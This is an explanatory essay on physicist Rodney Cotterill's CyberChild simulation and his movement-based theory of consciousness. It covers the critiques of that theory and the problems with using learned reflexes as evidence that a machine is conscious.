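# Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild: a simulated infant as a test of machine consciousness

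## Who was Rodney Cotterill, and how did he come to study consciousness?

CyberChild is a computer simulation of a very young infant's body and nervous system. Rodney Cotterill (1933–2007), a physicist at the Technical University of Denmark, first described it in 2003. Like most people who simulate brains, he wanted a model that would help him understand something, but he also thought that his simulated baby might become conscious and that an observer might be able to tell. Cotterill (2003), in *CyberChild*, conceded that no hint of consciousness had emerged so far, but he knew of no fundamental reason why it could not. The project belongs to machine consciousness, the research that models consciousness, or tries to produce it, in computers or robots. It is interesting because Cotterill had a definite theory of which brain circuits produce consciousness and proposed to test it by simulating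 them.

### Experience, and what a machine could have of it

Here, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, such as how a toothache feels or how red looks. Philosophers call a single felt quality a quale (plural qualia). In *Evolution, Cognition, Consciousness, Intelligence and Creativity*, a lecture for the American Museum of Natural History in New York, Cotterill (2003) explained the quale of pain as the actual painfulness of pain, as opposed to the mere fact of it. We can know that a body registers damage and pulls away without knowing whether the damage hurts.

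That further question is a version of what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem, which is to explain why brain processes come with any experience at all. In *Progress in machine consciousness*, a review of the field, Gamez (2008) contrasts it with the "easy" problem of explaining how people tell stimuli apart, integrate information, focus attention and report their mental states. The "easy" problem isn't really easy, but researchers have some idea how to approach it, by looking for the mechanism behind each ability. Apparently, someone could describe the whole mechanism behind an experience and still not know why it feels like anything.

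Cotterill told his New York audience that a full explanation of consciousness would have to cover how it evolved, how it arises from the brain's anatomy and physiology, and what advantage it confers. Someone would then still have to characterise the sensations scientifically. He thought Chalmers was right to call this last part hard, and he repeated Chalmers's warning that it might be unsolvable. In 2024, a contributor to the Danish science magazine Aktuel Naturvidenskab still considered most philosophical and scientific theories of consciousness far from their goal.

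Many neuroscientists set the hard problem aside and look for neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies a conscious experience. Finding a correlate of pain would identify the activity that accompanies it without explaining why that activity hurts. Cotterill announced CyberChild as a search for neural correlates, a modest-sounding aim, but he also hoped that consciousness would appear in the simulation, which was much more ambitious.

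Modelling consciousness is different from producing it, though researchers do not always distinguish the two. Gamez sorts the work into four kinds. Some researchers build machines that behave as conscious people do. Some model abilities that accompany consciousness, such as imagination and emotion. Some copy an architecture that, according to a theory, causes or correlates with human consciousness, and some want to build a machine that really has experiences. A machine could succeed at the first three without feeling anything. Gamez compares this to modelling the price of gold, which a computer can do without containing any gold.

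CyberChild falls on both sides of this divide. It is an ordinary, unobjectionable scientific model of brain architecture, but it is also a possible subject of experience. Gamez cites Cotterill's simulated infant as a case where consciousness might emerge in a machine even though nobody yet understood what causes it.

### From crystals to nerve cells

Before he studied consciousness, Cotterill was a materials scientist who did much of his work by computer simulation. He took a first-class degree at University College London, a master's at Yale and a doctorate at Cambridge. He spent five years at Argonne National Laboratory outside Chicago, and in 1967 joined the Technical University of Denmark, where he remained.

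One early example concerns a stray atom. Martin and Cotterill (1972), in *Interstitial migration in FCC lattice*, simulated a crystal with one atom too many, lodged between the regular sites, to see how it would move. They used molecular dynamics, a method that is simple to state. The programmer specifies how any two atoms act on each other. Here that was the Lennard-Jones rule, on which a pair of atoms at distance r has the energy

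4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶],

where σ sets the size of the atoms and ε the strength of the attraction. Atoms that come too close repel each other violently, and atoms a little further apart attract weakly. The computer adds up the forces on every atom, moves each one a tiny step according to Newton's laws, and begins again. Nobody tells the stray atom where to go. Martin and Cotterill put the crystal on a graphics screen and watched. The extra atom mostly shared a site with one of the regular atoms, and it travelled by a cooperative movement of atoms. Near the melting point it spent about 30 per cent of its time in another arrangement, in the gap between six neighbours.

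Cotterill's work on melting comes closer to CyberChild, because there he had a theory to test. According to the dislocation theory, a solid melts because dislocations multiply within it. Dislocations are line-shaped faults where the planes of atoms no longer match up. In *Molecular dynamics studies of melting*, Kristensen, Jensen and Cotterill (1974) put random dislocations into a perfect model crystal, let the atoms around each fault settle, and calculated how the thermodynamic quantities changed across the transition. In *Order-disorder transition produced by dislocations in an FCC Lennard-Jones solid*, Jensen, Kristensen and Cotterill (1975) kept inserting dislocations until the crystal was saturated, and found that the atoms had taken on a liquid-like structure.

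So dislocations are enough to make a crystal look like a liquid. But the researchers had put them in by hand, and a real crystal might melt in some other way, so they also ran a full simulation of melting without inserting any faults. Small dislocation loops formed anyway, and their concentration rose as the melting went on. The loops might accompany the melting without causing it, and the three physicists claimed only that both simulations supported the theory. Cotterill won a prize in 1978 for his pioneering work in computer simulation, and in 1984 the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elected him a fellow.

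By then he was moving through biophysics towards the brain, and he continued to work with computer simulations. In August 1986 brain modellers met for three days at a hotel in Copenhagen, and Cotterill edited their papers. Cotterill (1988), *Computer Simulation in Brain Science*, contains thirty-five papers over 584 pages, on topics from the single neuron to smell and vision. One part deals with spin glasses, which helps to explain why a physicist was working with brain modellers. A spin glass is a magnet whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions, so it can settle into many different stable states. In the 1980s physicists noticed that a network of simple model neurons behaves in much the same way, and that each stable state can serve as a stored memory. Physicists who had studied disordered solids therefore already knew some of the mathematics for modelling these networks.

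The volume's *Preface* defends simulation on practical grounds, since a computer allows researchers to imitate processes that are difficult to monitor in experiments and perhaps impossible to handle by theoretical analysis. It also stresses how much the cerebral cortex differs from ordinary computer hardware. Cotterill still held both views later on, believing that a desktop computer could simulate the brain even though the brain works nothing like one.

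His second edited collection, *Models of Brain Function*, appeared in 1990. By then, modellers were replacing symmetrical arrays of idealised neurons with models based on the brain's actual wiring. Cotterill's theory of consciousness depends on that wiring, specifically on which parts of the brain connect to which. He developed the theory during the 1990s in a series of papers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which later published the description of CyberChild.

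Cotterill's post remained in physics. *Rodney M J Cotterill* (Arrabales Moreno, 2007) listed him in March 2007 as an emeritus professor in the university's physics department. He died that June. Henrik Bohr, Claus Nielsen and Bjørn Nielsen titled their obituary in a local Danish newspaper "En idérig, original forsker" (an original researcher, rich in ideas). An expanded edition of *The Material World*, his popular guide to materials, came out the following year with a chapter he had added on the mind.

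### The brain as a machine

Cotterill first presented his view of the mind to general readers in *No Ghost in the Machine* (Cotterill, 1989). The title refers to a phrase the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used to mock Descartes's picture of the soul as a ghost in a machine. According to the publisher's summary, the book argues that the soul is humanity's greatest self-delusion, that the brain is nothing more than a complex organic machine, and that modern science forces people to revise religious and ethical dogma. The summary was written to sell the book, so it is a better guide to Cotterill's conclusions than to his reasoning.

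Some of the reasoning appears in the New York lecture fourteen years later, in which Cotterill criticized dualism, the idea that mind and body are separable. He understood its appeal, because if mind and soul are the same thing, a soul that survives death still has a mind to make survival worthwhile. But he counted dualism among the old assumptions that science might have to question to make progress on consciousness, and his own account of attention was meant to work without any mysterious outside agency.

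The argument that a computer could be conscious because the brain is a conscious machine depends on a further premise, that a computer can have whatever makes the brain conscious by running a program. The philosopher John Searle accepted that brains are machines but rejected this premise. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, which Gamez reviews, a person who knows no Chinese takes in Chinese characters, follows a set of rules, and passes suitable characters back out. Searle held that the person could follow rules that modelled a mind perfectly and still understand nothing. Someone can therefore reject the idea of a soul and still doubt that a simulated brain would be conscious. To persuade anyone that it would be, Cotterill had to explain what in the brain makes it conscious, as well as argue against the soul.

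### *Enchanted Looms* and the question of conscious computers

Cotterill took on that task in his largest book on the subject, *Enchanted Looms* (1998), which has eleven chapters and 508 pages. The title comes from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who pictured the waking brain as an enchanted loom, with points of light for shuttles, weaving patterns that never last. Cotterill's plural "looms" fits his subtitle, *Conscious Networks in Brains and Computers*.

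Amini's (2001) review, *Enchanted Looms*, divides the book into three parts. The introduction and "The ultimate black box" give an overview of the problem and a history of attempts to treat the mind as physics. The next six chapters, from "Under the lid" to "The first half second", cover the anatomy and physiology of the cortex in great detail and consider how a theory of computation could explain what it does. ("The first half second" presumably refers to experiments by Benjamin Libet and colleagues, who found that awareness of a tap on the hand takes about half a second to develop.) Cotterill doesn't get to sensation, thought, emotion, intelligence and language until the third part, which consists of "Midwives of reflection", "The depth of reason" and "The message and the medium".

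Cotterill deliberately made readers wait a long time for his discussion of consciousness. He worked from the bottom up, starting with what physiologists know about individual nerve cells and building towards a picture of many cells together. The top-down alternative starts with the behaviour of a whole person and infers what underlies it. He agreed that a complete explanation would need both approaches, but he thought nobody could properly appreciate the top-down approach without first seeing how far the bottom-up one goes. He also insisted, as Amini reports, on distinguishing computational networks merely inspired by the brain from the brain's real neuronal networks, which he thought anyone who wanted to understand consciousness should study.

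Cotterill's stated reason for the project was an "ultimate need to judge" whether computers with consciousness are likely to appear within the foreseeable future. This is fairly cautious, since it leaves the question open. The publisher of *Enchanted Looms* (1998) more boldly described him as arguing that it will soon be possible to create consciousness in computers. He may well have believed it, but John Mueller, reviewing the book, praised him for avoiding hyperbole and for being honest about what remained unknown. By 2003, Cotterill claimed only that consciousness could "ultimately" develop in his simulation.

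Given that aim, a simulation was close to the obvious next step. If consciousness depends on the brain's real circuitry, then the place to look for it in a machine is a computer that runs a model of that circuitry, however clever other computers may become. The circuitry is also full of loops in which signals change as they circulate, and the 1988 preface had recommended simulating this kind of process because theory might not be able to handle it. A simulation also lets an experimenter read the state of every simulated nerve cell group at every moment, which nobody can do with a living child.

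The choice of a baby fits the same view. Cotterill thought that people find consciousness hard to pin down because they confuse it with its products. He compared conscious experience to tall oaks and the mechanism underneath to a little acorn. If the mechanism is small and its products come later, a researcher can leave out language, reasoning and most of adult life, and look for the mechanism in a baby, which has developed few of those products.

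Crystals had been easier to study in one respect, because physicists have an agreed way to tell whether a model has melted. They plot the pair distribution function, which gives the likelihood of finding a second atom at a certain distance from a first, relative to a random scatter. A crystal produces sharp peaks even at long range, while a liquid produces a few broad ones that soon flatten out. The simulated liquid did not need to be wet, because the question was how atoms arrange themselves, and the curve shows that. There is no such curve for consciousness, and a newborn cannot report what it feels. Before Cotterill could learn anything from a simulated infant, he had to say what consciousness enables an animal to do, so that he would know what to watch for. He started from the movement of muscles.

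## How did Cotterill think movement produces consciousness?

Cotterill built his theory of consciousness on the observation that an animal can act on the world around it only by moving. Hunting, fleeing, writing a letter and giving a lecture are all done by contracting muscles. He summarized the theory in July 2003 in the James Arthur Lecture, the New York museum's annual lecture on the evolution of the human brain. He told his audience that all any creature has ever had to remember is how to move in the conditions it meets.

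Sherrington had already made this observation, and in 1952 the neurobiologist Roger Sperry complained that his colleagues studied what enters the brain through the senses and neglected what leaves it for the muscles. Amini (2004) recounts this history in *Behaviourism is Back!* and notes that the "motor theory of mind", which Cotterill wanted to revive, never gained much influence in debates about consciousness.

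### Movement first, sensation second

Cotterill thought that, except in reflexes, an animal moves without waiting for a prompt, and its movement produces sensory feedback from the surroundings. He called this self-paced probing and compared each movement to a question. By taking a step, the animal asks whether the ground is still there, and the pressure on its sole is the answer. According to Cotterill, most scientists assume without argument that consciousness instead comes between a stimulus and a response, as when someone sees words on a page, contemplates them, and then acts or doesn't. He suspected that people had generalised from reflexes such as the knee jerk, in which the doctor's tap does come before the kick.

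Perception often seems passive, so Cotterill had to show that it involves movement. One of his examples was honeybees, which judge how far they have flown by how much scenery passes them. Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues showed this by sending bees down a short tube with a chequered lining, after which the bees' dances at the hive signalled a flight of tens of metres. Cotterill also claimed that a blind person cannot read Braille if somebody else slides the text beneath a stationary finger. This claim is too strong, because in experiments published in 1991, people did about as well with raised letters when the letters moved as when their fingers did.

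He spent longer on a puzzle about counting letters. The reader reads aloud once the sentence "Finished files are the result of months of scientific study combined with the wisdom ..." and counts the Fs. There are six, but most people, like Cotterill himself, find only three because they miss the F in each "of". He argued that they miss it because it sounds like a V. Someone looking for Fs unknowingly prepares the lips and tongue to make the F sound, and "of" does not require that movement. He ruled out the shortness of the word as the cause, since the same people find nearly all the Ns in a sentence about gnus, including those in "no", "in" and "on". He concluded that conscious attention always activates the part of the brain that directs the muscles.

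Three missed letters are weak evidence for this. Readers tend to overlook letters in very common words such as "of". Even if the sound is responsible, readers might be comparing the letters with remembered sounds, without involving any muscles, so the puzzle shows at most that reading is not purely visual.

### The loop

In Cotterill's circuit diagram of the mammalian brain, the route that matters for consciousness is a loop. Signals from the senses go first to the sensory areas of the cortex, then converge on the premotor and supplementary motor areas, which plan the movements that the primary motor area triggers. Cotterill called these planning areas the muscle-directing region. When this region issues a plan, it also sends a copy, called an efference copy, back to the sensory areas, giving them advance notice of the feedback to expect. The animal can ignore feedback that matches, but if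 a foot meets a tree root, the mismatch makes the failed step the focus of attention.

An animal receives more signals than it can deal with, so attention needs a gate. Most sensory signals reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Cotterill assigned the gating to the thalamic reticular nucleus, which lets some signals through and blocks others. The anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the cortex, controls the gate and is also a main destination for pain signals. He thought this combination made sense, because an animal that explores by bumping into things always risks getting hurt.

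Signals can also go round the loop without moving the muscles, which is what Cotterill took thinking to be. The brain simulates a movement and its expected feedback without making the movement. People can imagine hearing themselves speak because a copy of the speech command reaches the sensory areas even when they are silent. The prefrontal cortex holds rival plans in working memory until only one is left. The basal ganglia, which supply drive, contain two interwoven kinds of tissue. Cotterill suspected that one handles actual movements and the other imagined ones, which would let a person walk while thinking about something else.

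Cotterill had revised the anatomy over the years. In *On the neural correlates of consciousness* (1997), he described a "vital triangle" of the sensory cortex, a "master module" and the intralaminar nuclei, another part of the thalamus. In *Enchanted Looms*, the anterior cingulate's key role was to veto actions at the last moment, so that the loop stayed ready to act without acting. Igor Aleksander, a professor of neural systems engineering, explained this version in *A loopy model of mind* (2000), his review for Times Higher Education. He liked Cotterill's use of an engineer's knowledge of what keeps complicated loops stable, but wished he had compared his model with its more controversial rivals. Aleksander also warned that the model would be hard to test, because a hypothesis about consciousness has to connect brain measurements with people's reports of what they feel.

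### Schemata, pain and muscles that can do one thing at a time

The loop stores and retrieves schemata. A schema links a sequence of movements to the sensory feedback it normally brings, so it contains a prediction. An infant learning to walk has to attend to every step. Once the infant has the schema, it can walk automatically and attend to where it is going. Working memory can join simple schemata into longer ones, and Cotterill suspected that dreaming stores the results, which would explain why infants dream so much.

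Cotterill called the end product a novel context-specific reflex. One of his test sentences is about a forest ranger who did not permit people to enter a park without a permit, and practised readers stress the verb and the noun differently without thinking about it. The psychologist Max Velmans took this as evidence that people process information unconsciously. Cotterill replied that the response is automatic only because the reader once learned it with full attention, syllable by syllable. For him, the evolutionary advantage of consciousness was that it let a creature acquire new reflexes within its lifetime instead of being limited to those it was born with.

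Cotterill proposed that qualia, or raw sensations, arise when attention accompanies a schema. In the 1998 book, which Amini quotes at length, he traced qualia to the need to monitor what the surroundings' response to a voluntary movement means for the body. On this view, pain hurts because the brain is evaluating the result of something the animal did. Emotion is related, but it reflects how well the animal's current drive fits its situation. A good fit produces good feelings, and a poor fit produces bad ones.

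Cotterill also used the muscles to explain why experience seems to come in a single stream. A muscle can be in only one state at a time, so the brain must not send it conflicting commands. The premotor area therefore acts as a bottleneck that allows only one compatible set of movements, and consciousness must form a single stream as a result. Cotterill gave the example of a practised eater who can attend to a conversation while eating with their fingers and never bite them, because the premotor area keeps the hand and jaw from making conflicting movements.

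This explains why people don't bite their fingers better than it explains the unity of experience. Someone lying still can see a red curtain and hear rain at the same moment, and the two experiences don't require conflicting movements. Cotterill's own theory also lets a person carry out one action while thinking about another, so the bottleneck has to let two streams through at once, though the person attends to only one. *The Disunity of Consciousness* (O'Brien and Opie, 1998) also challenges the common assumption that a person's experience at any moment is a single thing.

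### Half a second, and other evidence

The lecture cites Libet's finding that a person becomes aware of a tap on the hand about 500 milliseconds after it happens. His group worked in the 1970s with patients who were awake during brain surgery. The signal from a tap reaches the sensory cortex in about 40 milliseconds. The group could also produce a tingling in the hand by stimulating that patch of cortex directly, but patients felt nothing unless the stimulation lasted at least 350 milliseconds. The group estimated the delay by asking patients which came first, a real tap on one hand or an artificial one on the other. The delay is much longer than the time a signal needs to travel the whole length of the brain by the shortest route, which is at most about 100 milliseconds.

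Cotterill thought that in the meantime the signals were going round the loop, changing as they went and calling up memories, until they settled into one sequence of movements. The timing also suited his theory of reading. A speech sound takes at least 50 milliseconds to pronounce, so half a second is time for ten at most, and a reader who reaches the ranger's first "permit" has already had time to work out the context.

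If the figure is right, awareness needs more than one quick pass of signals through the brain, but the delay does not show which route they take. Signals could circulate among the sensory areas without reaching the muscle-directing region, or activity in one place could build up slowly to a threshold. The figure is also open to doubt, because the cortex does not normally receive a tap as an electric current, and the patients did not experience the real taps as late. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the Observer*, reject the idea of a place in the brain where "it all comes together" for the benefit of consciousness. Without such a place, there need not be an exact moment when a tap becomes conscious, and the 500 milliseconds may not measure one. Signals do converge at one point in Cotterill's loop, but he could fairly reply that they meet there to arrange a movement and that there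 is no inner observer.

Cotterill had more direct evidence that the parts of the brain in his proposed loop are active. Brain scans by Shigeo Kinomura and colleagues showed activity in these parts while people paid attention to something they saw. Another group found that the muscle-directing region becomes active when a person merely expects sensory input. These results fit the theory, but a scan that adds up activity over many seconds can't show signals travelling around the loop.

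Later work has supported his account of efference copies. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) uses another name for much the same signals. It describes recordings from inside human skulls that trace the signal for speech to the ventral premotor cortex, part of the muscle-directing region in Cotterill's account. The auditory cortex responds less to a person's own voice than to a recording of it, and inner speech reduces auditory cortex activity in a similar way. This is good evidence that silent speech resembles a movement, but it doesn't show that all thought does, let alone all experience.

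If consciousness requires the brain region that directs the muscles, losing that region should end consciousness. Cotterill cited Phineas Gage, the railway worker who in 1848 survived an iron rod through the front of his head. The rod destroyed much of his prefrontal cortex and changed his character, but it spared the region that directs the muscles, and he stayed conscious. Any theory that places consciousness outside the prefrontal cortex also predicts that he would stay conscious.

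The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who had reviewed *Enchanted Looms* in 2000, looked for cases that would distinguish between the theories. In *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, he begins with a 1963 experiment that Cotterill's book had used. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised two kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day when one walked about in a harness while the other hung in a cradle. After ten days the passive kitten did not blink at approaching objects, guided its paws badly and failed to avoid apparent drops. But it wasn't blind, and it soon recovered. Prinz thinks it may have seen just what the other kitten saw without having learned how to respond. He adds that a woman who had never been able to move her eyes had relatively normal vision, and that he knows of no movement-control system whose damage causes blindness.

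Cotterill could answer some of this, because his theory requires planning, and a paralysed person can still plan. But that answer doesn't cover damage to the planning areas. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, finds that only damage to the brain's oldest regions seems to abolish experience, and that some people and animals without a cortex still behave as though they have experiences. Behaviour is an uncertain guide to experience. But if Coppola is right, the muscle-directing region, which is part of the cortex, may shape much of what people experience without being necessary for experience.

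### Did thought grow out of reflexes?

Cotterill saw thought as simulated action. The Swedish neuroscientist Germund Hesslow had proposed something similar in 1994, and Cotterill found the basic idea so obvious that he wondered what else thought could be. But they disagreed about how thought arose. As Cotterill read him, Hesslow treated the internal loop as an elaboration of the reflex. In this view, animals first responded to stimuli outwardly and later learned to run the same processes internally. Cotterill thought this got the order backwards, because it left out the internal drive that makes an animal move unprompted.

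He also objected that if simulation merely internalised outward behaviour, speech could have come before consciousness, which he found bizarre. In his own account, consciousness appeared when evolution made new connections between parts of the brain that already did simpler jobs, and speech and other newly learned skills came afterwards. But calling something bizarre is a weak argument, and Cotterill concedes a good deal to Hesslow's account. In animals that he thought unconscious, the cerebellum already made predictions and efference copies already steadied the eyes.

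His position was also fairly new. *Enchanted Looms* (1998) had called the brain "a stimulus-response device", in a phrase Amini quotes, and Cotterill had described his approach there as "quasi-behaviourism". His later article *Did Consciousness Evolve from Self-Paced Probing of the Environment* (2000) argues that the reflex can't be the foundation of consciousness, because reflexes require a nervous system and the simplest organisms have none. Cotterill (2000), in *On Brain and Mind*, presented that article as a summary of his more recent thoughts. Amini's essay, which concentrates on the 1998 book, hails him as a sign that behaviourism is back, but by then he had publicly rejected the stimulus-response view.

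Cotterill's model organism was the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which swims forward when its flagella turn one way and tumbles onto a new course when they turn the other. According to the lecture, the bacterium has no senses, and the amount of food it has recently absorbed determines which way its flagella turn. But Julius Adler had already shown in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't digest, so it must be detecting the chemicals themselves. It does this with receptor proteins in its membrane. If an experimenter suddenly adds an attractant to the water, the cells respond by tumbling less for a while, even though their own swimming didn't cause the change.

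Cotterill's example is partly right. The bacterium does have to move to find out where the food is, because it finds its way by swimming and comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. But the bacterium, the simplest case Cotterill could find, both probes and responds, and it gives no reason to think that one came first.

### Is telling self from world the same as being conscious?

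Even if the loop does everything Cotterill said, it might explain how an animal learns and plans without explaining why any of this feels like something. Philosophers often put this challenge in terms of zombies, imaginary creatures that behave just as people do but feel nothing. Cotterill answered that an animal trying something new must distinguish the input it has caused from the input it hasn't, because it can control only what it causes. Without this distinction, it would not be aware that it was the agent of its own actions.

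He then borrowed a story from the philosopher Ned Block. A biographer of Mark Twain notices that a man named Samuel Clemens went everywhere Twain went and did everything Twain did, and finally realises they were the same man. Likewise, Cotterill said, the raw sensations by which an animal tells the two kinds of input apart are consciousness itself, rather than something that accompanies it.

If consciousness were the same thing as drawing this distinction, nobody would have to explain why the two occur together, just as a biographer who knows that Twain was Clemens doesn't have to explain why Clemens always turned up too. But the biographer first had to establish that he did, and consciousness and this distinction don't always seem to occur together. Whitford and Ford report efference copies even in nematodes and crickets, which Cotterill thought were unconscious. In a chirping cricket, a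 single nerve cell dampens the response of the hearing neurons to the insect's own song. In schizophrenia the mechanism works badly, and patients may hear their own inner speech as somebody else's voice, yet they remain conscious. Cotterill knew about these patients and inferred that the fault must be selective.

Cotterill's theory also has trouble explaining what happens when a person is touched. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, accepts that efference copies matter, but points out that they explain only how the brain discounts sensations an animal causes itself. They don't explain why a person feels anything when an object hits a motionless finger. He proposes treating the sensation as a small bodily reaction with its own efference copy.

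Cotterill's best reply would be that the distinction counts only as part of a larger system with attention, evaluation and working memory. He did say that consciousness needs all of these, which would exclude the cricket. But the zombie objection then applies to the larger system. A robot can subtract the predicted effects of its own movements from its sensor readings, and engineers could give it a memory and a way of setting priorities. That would leave open whether the robot was *aware* of being the agent, which the argument was supposed to settle. Amini similarly complains that even if every detail of the neurophysiology in the 1998 book is right, the book doesn't explain why some neural firings feel like the taste of avocado and others like nothing at all.

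Amini also doubts Cotterill's evolutionary assumptions about cognition, which may have developed as a by-product of larger brains that evolution favoured for other reasons. Cotterill has a partial answer, since learning new skills would plausibly help an animal leave more offspring, but he lacks evidence that the learning requires experience. Jon Opie began his review, *Consciousness in the loops* (2000), by observing that researchers disagree about what a theory of consciousness should explain. Cotterill's theory has considerable merit as an account of how animals acquire skills, but its account of why they feel rests on an identity that he asserted without establishing it.

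### Bees at play

At the end of the lecture, Cotterill guessed which animals are conscious and proposed play as possibly the best sign. He expected a creature able to learn new schemata to spend energy on seemingly wasteful play when young, acting on its surroundings to see how they respond. He believed that all mammals play, and so that all of them are conscious and can feel pain. He allowed that birds might be conscious too. He excluded honeybees, which he considered unthinking automatons. A bee can learn to associate a cue with a reward, but he saw nothing like the mammalian attention mechanism in its nervous system, and he held that it never learns new movements.

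Experiments with bumblebees have since made this hard to maintain. In 2017 Lars Chittka's group in London reported teaching bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Some learned by watching another bee and then improved on its method by choosing a nearer ball, which looks very like a new schema. In 2022 the group let 45 bumblebees walk to their food along a clear path with small wooden balls on either side. Bees repeatedly left the path to roll the balls for no reward, one of them 117 times. Younger bees rolled more than older ones. In a separate test, bees preferred a chamber whose colour they had come to associate with balls.

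Cotterill would have had to give up either the claim that play is a good sign of consciousness or the claim that consciousness requires the mammalian circuit. If play is a good sign, some insects are probably conscious without that circuit. If the circuit is required, an animal can play without being conscious, so watching it play won't show whether it is conscious. Tracing consciousness to movement does not settle which claim to give up. The psychologist Arthur Reber also traces the mind back to locomotion, and he concludes that the most primitive species already have experiences.

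## What was CyberChild, and how was it supposed to reveal consciousness?

With CyberChild, Cotterill could build a simplified version of the circuit he thought consciousness required and watch what a simulated creature that had it would do. Bumblebees, by contrast, play without that circuit. Cotterill's 2003 paper gave a first, brief description of the project. Gamez, who was in touch with him about it in December 2006, describes the simulated body and its nervous system in more detail than the paper's abstract does.

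### Milk, urine and a wet diaper

The simulated infant has a stomach, a bladder and a blood glucose level. It has two senses, hearing and touch, as well as muscle spindles, which detect how far a muscle has stretched. Its muscles let it do little more than cry, raise a feeding bottle to its mouth and hold in urine.

Cotterill gave CyberChild pain receptors that respond to a full bladder and to an unchanged diaper. They also respond to hunger, but only when both the milk in its stomach and the sugar in its blood are low. Requiring both is sensible, because an infant that has just drunk its fill still has low blood sugar until it digests the milk, and it shouldn't keep crying for more. "Pain" here is the name of a signal, and Cotterill hoped to find out whether that signal hurts.

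The infant may start with a full stomach, but everything it does uses energy, so its glucose falls. Once its stomach is nearly empty as well, the pain receptors respond and the infant cries. A human operator has to work out what is wrong and supply milk. The infant lifts the bottle and drinks, its glucose rises, and the hunger signal stops. As the infant metabolises the milk, the program turns it into urine, which collects in the bladder until the receptors respond again. The infant can tense its bladder muscle to hold the urine in, but its bladder stays full. If it releases the urine, it lies in a wet diaper that it can't change. Meanwhile, its glucose is falling again. If the glucose reaches zero, the infant counts as dead.

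Gamez points out that the infant cannot survive on its own and ultimately depends on communicating its state to the operator. A fixed rule of crying whenever the pain receptors respond might be enough if the operator were attentive. But if the infant has only one cry, the operator has to guess whether it needs milk or a clean diaper, and the infant's glucose runs down in the meantime. The infant could therefore get what it needs sooner by learning to cry differently for each.

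### Twenty switches for each part of the brain

The simulated brain contains areas that correspond to parts of a real one. Gamez lists, among others, the premotor and supplementary motor areas, the thalamic nuclei, the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. He also lists the frontal eye fields, which plan eye movements. Their inclusion is odd because the simulated infant cannot see. Perhaps Cotterill was copying the whole mammalian circuit, or meant to add eyes later.

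Each area has twenty units. Each unit stands for a group of nerve cells and is either on or off. At any moment, about half the units in an area are on. The connections between areas follow the known anatomy of the brain and include the efference-copy connections that Cotterill considered vital to consciousness.

Some arithmetic gives a sense of the scale. If exactly ten of the twenty units are on, the number of possible patterns in one area is the number of ways to choose ten things from twenty:

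20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

No other number of active units allows as many patterns. Two areas together have the square of this number, about 34 billion, so even this small brain could be in far more states than anyone could list.

But a network can store far fewer patterns than it can be in. In the classic memory networks that physicists based on spin glasses, the limit is about 0.14 random patterns per unit, so an area of twenty units could store about three. CyberChild was wired differently, so this is only a rough guide. Its network was also very small. Fifteen areas would have 300 units in total, and a nematode worm, which Cotterill thought unconscious, has 302 nerve cells. Each of his units stood for many cells, but a group of cells that can only be on or off together carries no more information at any moment than a single on-off cell.

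Cotterill evidently thought that the route signals take matters more than the number of cells. If he was right, a small network with the right connections might be enough for consciousness. But CyberChild left out what happens inside the groups of cells, such as the timing of individual cells, and consciousness might depend on that.

### Why a baby?

Cotterill chose crying, feeding and bladder control because they matter at the earliest stage of human life. They also kept the project manageable, because a simulated infant without sight doesn't need the large parts of the cortex that deal with vision.

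A simulated baby also suits a test that depends on new reflexes. Its programmer can list exactly which responses it starts with, which nobody can do for a human infant, so any other response must come from what has happened to it since. Because it starts with so few responses, a new one should be easy to notice.

The drawback is that people disagree about how much a human newborn experiences. Even a perfect copy of a newborn would inherit that uncertainty.

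### The proposed test

Cotterill believed that an observer might infer consciousness from CyberChild's behaviour and from its ability to acquire new reflexes during its lifetime. According to Gamez, Cotterill planned to look for conscious behaviours, such as CyberChild changing how it communicated with the operator, and to link them to neural correlates in the network.

In his New York lecture, Cotterill described how an ordinary baby learns to roll over. Lying on its back, it discovers that twisting its head, then its shoulders, then its hips will turn it onto its stomach with very little effort. The baby has combined simpler movements into a new schema. CyberChild couldn't roll over, but it might have learned, for example, to stop crying and lift its arm when it heard the operator coming. The experimenter could then have checked the record of the network's activity. If signals had circulated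 through the efference-copy loop while CyberChild was learning the response, and had died down once the response was automatic, Cotterill would have had a candidate for the neural correlate of consciousness.

According to Cotterill's theory, consciousness lets an animal acquire new reflexes. But the new response would show that CyberChild was conscious only if nothing could acquire new reflexes without consciousness. Cotterill did believe something like this. He told his New York audience that an animal without consciousness never expands its repertoire of movements during its lifetime.

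Earlier machines were already a reason to doubt it. Jeffrey Krichmar and Gerald Edelman's robot Darwin VII, which had about 20,000 simulated nerve cells, "tasted" metal blocks by measuring how well they conducted electricity. It learned to tell from the pattern on a block whether it would taste good. Krichmar and Edelman did not explicitly link their Darwin robots to consciousness, so Gamez left the robots out of his review.

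A computer game on sale seven years before Cotterill published his paper was an even closer precedent. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996), in *Creatures*, described the game's virtual pets, each with a neural network and an internal design inspired by animal biology. The pets got hungry through a simple energy metabolism, learned during their lifetimes and could pick up a few words from the player.

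Cotterill accepted that honeybees learn associations between cues and rewards, and he didn't think them conscious. To say that these machines had learned only such associations, he needed a way to distinguish a learned association from a novel context-specific reflex, and sensitivity to context isn't enough. His own example was a reader who pronounces "permit" correctly as a verb and then as a noun. Speech synthesisers could do this in the 1990s, some after learning from examples, and nobody took it as a sign that they were conscious.

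If a conscious CyberChild had a 90 per cent chance of learning a new cry and an unconscious one had an 80 per cent chance (both figures are invented), seeing it learn would multiply the odds that it was conscious by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Someone who had put those odds at one to a hundred would hardly change their mind. Learning would be strong evidence of consciousness only if an unconscious CyberChild were very unlikely to learn, and this is the part of the theory that most needs support.

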